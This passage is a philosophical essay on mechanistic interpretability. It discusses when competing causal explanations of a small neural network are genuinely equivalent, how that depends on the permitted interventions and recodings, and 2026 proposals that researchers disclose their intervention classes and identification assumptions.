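|---|---|---|---|
| inputs only | tied | tied | tied |
| internal units, but only into combinations that some input produces | tied | tied | broken |
| any one internal unit at a time | broken | tied | broken |
| any internal units, to any values | broken | broken | broken |
| the same, and a rival may also recode the internal variables | broken | broken | tied |

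The OR and threshold ties remain under the second rule because only unnatural states break them. In M*, every combination of D₁ and D₂ occurs on some input, so the rule permits fixing D₁, and the result still contradicts M.

The tie between M and M* is the easiest to break under the first four rules, but it is the only one that remains under the fifth. This doesn't contradict the theorem about adding interventions, because M with the recoded map is a different explanation from the one that the earlier rules removed.

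Recoding doesn't restore the other ties, because a one-to-one recoding can rename the combinations of internal values but can't change how many of them lead to an output of 1. In both M and M*, two of the four combinations do. With four copies, 11 of the 16 combinations do for a threshold of two and 5 of the 16 for a threshold of three, so no recoding of the copies turns one into the other. In the OR network, three of the four combinations lead to an output of 1, compared with two of the four for {A} or {B}.

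The count assumes that the recoding does not change the input or output. If we swap 0 and 1 everywhere, "at least two copies are on" becomes "at least three copies are on", because the network outputs 0 exactly when at least three copies are 0. Most people would call this the same explanation under new names, but a criterion for genuine ties must still specify the permitted alignment maps as well as the permitted interventions.

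### The network's own parts

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes mechanistic interpretability as a form of scientific realism, a search for the one true algorithm behind a network's behaviour. The paper doesn't share this aim. The network contains D₁ and D₂ but not B₂, which someone has to calculate from them. A realist would therefore say that a fair test of M and M* sets D₁ and D₂, and M fails that test.

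This answer suits neural networks better than most systems, because researchers know a neural network's wiring. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, imagine a box with meters and knobs on the front. If the box contains an electrical circuit, someone can open it and follow the wires to find out which knob acts on which voltage. Nobody can do the same for an economy to find out whether a policy acts only on national income.

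Opening the box doesn't always settle whether a knob changes only one variable. Their second box contains hinged arms that can move in four independent ways. We could describe the arms by the position of one hinge and two angles, or by another set of four numbers, and the answer depends on which description we choose.

Parts of a neural network resemble the hinges. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ and the next layer multiplies the result by W₂. For any rotation R,

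W₂W₁x = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)x

The right-hand side describes a network whose hidden units are mixtures of the original ones but whose output is the same for every input, so the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either set of units. If each hidden unit instead replaces negative values with zero before passing them on, as in many networks, a rotation usually changes the output. There is then more reason to regard individual units as the network's real parts.

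Realists also have to decide whether to permit rotations, because in the trained network that compared pairs of objects, researchers found the expected algorithm only after rotating a layer. A realist who permits interventions only on single units must deny that the network uses this algorithm, while one who also permits rotations needs a reason to exclude other recodings. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider allowing only "natural" maps, or only maps that respect an independent theory of what the network represents. They point out that either restriction needs support from outside interventionism, because contrived recodings already provide the control that interventionists require.

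*The Dead Salmons* argues that the question of identifiability arises even for realists, since recovering the true algorithm requires evidence that singles it out. This is right about what anyone can learn, but it doesn't refute realism, because one explanation could be true even if no permitted test could identify it.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, defend a structuralist view, on which we can know the relations that equally good descriptions share, but not a uniquely correct set of variables. They compare this to describing the same geometry in Cartesian or polar coordinates. Applied to M and M*, the view implies that the internal state does record whether each pair matches, but that there is no further fact about whether its second variable is "really" the comparison of the last pair or the final answer. But Joshi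 and colleagues count two descriptions as equally good if they behave identically under all available interactions, so the verdict still depends on which interactions are available.

### Elementary actions

Janzing and Garrido Mejia begin with the actions because they want to avoid a circle. To know that an action intervenes only on X, we need to know that it affects other variables only through X, which already requires a causal model. They therefore start with a list of elementary actions and define causal relations from it. X causes Y if the list contains two types of action and no others:

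- actions that change X but preserve the relation between X and Y
- actions that leave X alone but change the relation

One of their examples is an urn of blue and red balls, say five of each. Players may replace a red ball with a blue one, or the reverse, and may add or remove red balls. Replacing a red ball with a blue one gives six blue and four red, so the total is still ten and the relation "red = 10 − blue" still holds. Adding a red ball instead leaves the number of blue balls at five but changes the relation to "red = 11 − blue". By the definition, the number of blue balls therefore causes the number of red balls.

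If players could add and remove blue balls instead of red ones, the number of red balls would be the cause. The replacement move is the same in both games, but it counts as an intervention on blue in one and on red in the other. Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit that this dependence on the other available actions may seem worrying, but they see no way to avoid it when inspecting the hardware gives no answer.

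M and M* are like the two games. The causal structure is M* if the elementary actions are fixing D₁ and fixing D₂, and M if they are the recoded interventions.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia leave open the general question of what makes an action elementary, but an experiment with a ball track suggests part of an answer. A child places a ball on a slope, and a sensor measures its speed at the bottom. An older child might choose higher starting positions, which wouldn't affect how speed depends on position. Moving the sensor would change that dependence without affecting the starting positions. To change the range of speeds while preserving what each speed indicates about the starting position, we would have to change both the child's behaviour and the sensor, and match the two changes carefully. Actions that don't require such matching are more elementary.

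By this standard, fixing D₁ is more elementary than the recoded intervention on B₁, which fixes D₁ and rewires D₂ to match. This favours M*. The standard helps less in choosing between single units and rotated directions. With one line of code, a programmer can set a single unit or shift a whole layer along a direction that mixes hundreds of units. The number of steps depends on which operations the programming language provides.

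Jørgensen and colleagues object that the definition requires at least one available action for every variable. If researchers can assign a treatment but can't alter the patients' background or how the treatment works, the graph fails the definition, even if it correctly describes what causes what. This matters less for neural networks, where researchers can alter any activation with code.

### Letting the purpose choose the questions

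According to *The Dead Salmons*, no set of causal questions is correct independently of what the researcher wants to do. Describing a network requires questions about ordinary runs, predicting it requires questions about new inputs, and controlling it requires questions about interventions. But once researchers fix the questions, the admissible explanations and the measure of error, the best explanation is an objective matter.

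In the OR network, a person who only wants to forecast outputs can use either {A} or {B}. An engineer who plans to delete unit A to save memory needs to know whether this will change the output. {B} correctly predicts that it won't, while {A} wrongly predicts that the output will drop to 0. Another engineer, worried that a fault might switch A on permanently, gets the right answer from {A} and the wrong one from {B}. Each question has one correct answer, which doesn't depend on what the person asking it chooses.

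Purposes are often too vague to select particular interventions. "Find out how the network works", a common aim in interpretability, is one example. A researcher can also choose a task that favours a preferred explanation. If the researcher leaves {B} and {A, B} off the list of candidates, {A} is the only circuit on the list that fits ordinary runs. *The Dead Salmons* acknowledges that its framework doesn't prevent such choices. It requires researchers to report them, so that readers can treat a short list of candidates as an assumption and not as a finding.

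### Predicting new behaviour

Geiger, Harding and Icard let any map count towards implementation, and use prediction to decide which of the implemented algorithms explain a network's behaviour. They find it hard to see what more than implementation we could ask of an explanation if we cared about only one task, on one fixed set of inputs, at one time.

Researchers usually care about more than that, including what the network will do after further training. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect an explanation to predict new cases well only if its variables correspond to something "native" to how the system works.

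An explanation that fits less well can even be better for prediction. Suppose a network follows M except on one input, where it treats two different faces as the same. An algorithm with that exception built in would fit perfectly. But Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that M may explain more if the wider system treats the network's response to that input as an error and tends to correct it. M would also be simpler, and simpler algorithms may be better guides to new behaviour.

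The same idea applies to damage. Suppose further training breaks D₁'s mechanism, which compares the first pair, so that it always returns "same". This would change the output of a network wired like M whenever the first pair differed, but it would not affect the output of one wired like M*. The recoded version of M can also describe the damage in the network wired like M*, but only as two changes that happen to cancel. M* is therefore the better guide if changes tend to affect one of the network's own mechanisms at a time.

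Some interventions may have a special status because they resemble changes that the network will really undergo, but which ones do is an empirical question. Janzing and Garrido Mejia mention a hypothesis that a change in experimental conditions usually alters only a few mechanisms. A failed hardware component might fit this hypothesis, but ordinary training is a less promising case because each step adjusts many of the network's weights at once. The relevant changes will therefore differ between training, deletion and hardware faults. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise expect the right restrictions on maps to vary between biological and artificial systems and between tasks.

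### Ties that better methods could break

Laudan and Leplin (1991), in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination*, argue that two theories are empirically equivalent only relative to the current state of science. New instruments change what scientists can observe. Scientists also revise the other assumptions they need to derive predictions from a theory, such as how a telescope works. Two theories that make the same predictions today may therefore make different ones later.

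The tie between thresholds of two and three fits this description. Researchers whose software could change only one unit at a time would find the two thresholds equivalent until the software could change several units at once.

Hoefer and Rosenberg (1994) argue in *Empirical Equivalence, Underdetermination, and Systems of the World* that the serious problem concerns complete theories of the world. Such a theory would already include the assumptions about telescopes, leaving nothing outside it to revise. A small network is close to a complete world in this sense, because researchers know every weight and can read or set every activation. If recoded interventions count, M and M* provably agree, so no future instrument could distinguish them.

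Laudan and Leplin also argue that theories with the same predictions can differ in how well they are supported, because evidence for a broader theory can favour one of them. For instance, if many similar networks compared pairs one at a time, we might expect the next one to do so too. But this wouldn't help someone who permits recoding, because M and M* would be tied in all those networks too.

Classical mechanics contains a similar pair. The Lagrangian formulation describes an object by its position and velocity, and the Hamiltonian formulation uses position and momentum. In simple cases momentum is mass times velocity, so we can convert either description into the other without losing information, and both predict the same motion. Now suppose someone doubles the mass of a 1 kg object moving at 2 metres per second "and changes nothing else".

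| | Mass (kg) | Velocity (m/s) | Momentum (kg m/s) | Kinetic energy (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| mass doubled, velocity fixed | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| mass doubled, momentum fixed | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The last two rows are different physical changes, and either formulation can describe both. The choice of variables affects only which one we call "changing the mass alone." Likewise, recoding M* as M affects only which change we call "changing one comparison alone."

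Philosophers still disagree about whether the two formulations describe the world in the same way. North (2009), in *The "Structure" of Physics*, argues that the Hamiltonian formulation needs less mathematical structure and is therefore the better guide to what exists. Barrett (2019), in *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, argues that the answer depends on how we define each formulation. A realist who prefers M* to M needs an argument like North's, because the predictions alone don't justify that preference.

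### Whether a relative verdict is arbitrary

A verdict on equivalence can depend on the permitted interventions without being arbitrary. Salt dissolves in water but not in cooking oil, so "salt is soluble" is incomplete until we name the liquid. Once we name it, whether salt dissolves doesn't depend on our preferences. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. We can't tell them apart by looking at them or weighing them, but we can with a magnet.

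Janzing and Garrido Mejia's example of a rabbit hutch shows that even the direction of causation can depend on the available actions without being a matter of taste. The two quantities are the total food the rabbits eat in a day and the amount per rabbit. When food is plentiful, adding rabbits raises only the total, while giving the rabbits an appetiser raises both, so by the definition the amount per rabbit causes the total. When food is scarce, adding rabbits lowers the amount per rabbit but leaves the total unchanged, while providing more food raises both, so the total causes the amount per rabbit. The definition is the same in both cases, and facts about the hutch determine the answer.

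Whether the tie between M and M* is genuine or apparent also depends on the permitted interventions. It is genuine relative to recoded interventions and apparent relative to interventions that fix D₁ and D₂.

The extra parameter sometimes makes no difference. The circuit {A, B} fits the OR network under all five rules in the table, so people who disagree about the rules can all still accept it. The parameter does the most harm when researchers choose it after seeing the results, for example by permitting recoding only because the plain map failed.

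### Declaring the permitted set

Two papers from 2026 propose that researchers state these choices. Joshi and colleagues ask authors to specify the quantity they are estimating, the class of interventions, and the equivalence class, meaning all the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. For the OR network, an author whose only intervention was to keep a circuit and set everything else to 0 would report that {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass, rather than calling {A} the mechanism.

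How small the class must be depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that finding the right group of dimensions may be enough to steer a model towards a certain kind of answer, even if the individual dimensions inside the group remain mixed. But editing one piece of knowledge requires separating the individual dimensions, and whether that is possible depends on the data. If sentiment and topic always change together, for example, no amount of such data is enough to tell the two features apart.

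Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, concentrate on the assumptions that connect an experiment to a causal conclusion. They want authors to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
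5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

The five steps don't require a paper to report the equivalence class. A paper could therefore follow all five and still present one circuit without mentioning that others passed the same tests.

Both groups also examined existing papers. Lin and Liu chose ten, and one person assessed them. None had a section on its assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None tested whether an assumption was false, but three partly checked how sensitive the results were. Five treated a score, such as how well a circuit reproduced the model's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would justify it, and three others did so in part.

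A second audit covered 30 papers and again found none with a section devoted to assumptions. This is weak evidence, because the two assessors saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have found such a section in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed any assumptions (their agreement score was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for assumptions, depending on how they resolved the disagreements.

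Joshi and colleagues assessed 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could interpret roughly half of the claims as stronger than the evidence. They present this as a sign of unsettled vocabulary, not of unreliable findings. The assessment relied partly on verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely, so the result doesn't prove that half of the claims were wrong.

Declarations would make papers easier to compare. But nobody can list the whole equivalence class for a language model, so authors could report only the rival explanations they had looked for. Lin and Liu also recognise that a required section could become boilerplate, and authors could avoid the requirement by describing their results without causal language.

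A complete and honest declaration would still leave the choice of interventions open. Suppose one paper declares that it fixed D₁ and D₂, and reports that M* passed and M failed. A second declares that it used recoded interventions and reports that M passed. Both reports are correct. A reader who wants to know what will happen if D₁ alone gets stuck at 0 should use the first paper, because fixing M's variables at constants never produces that fault.
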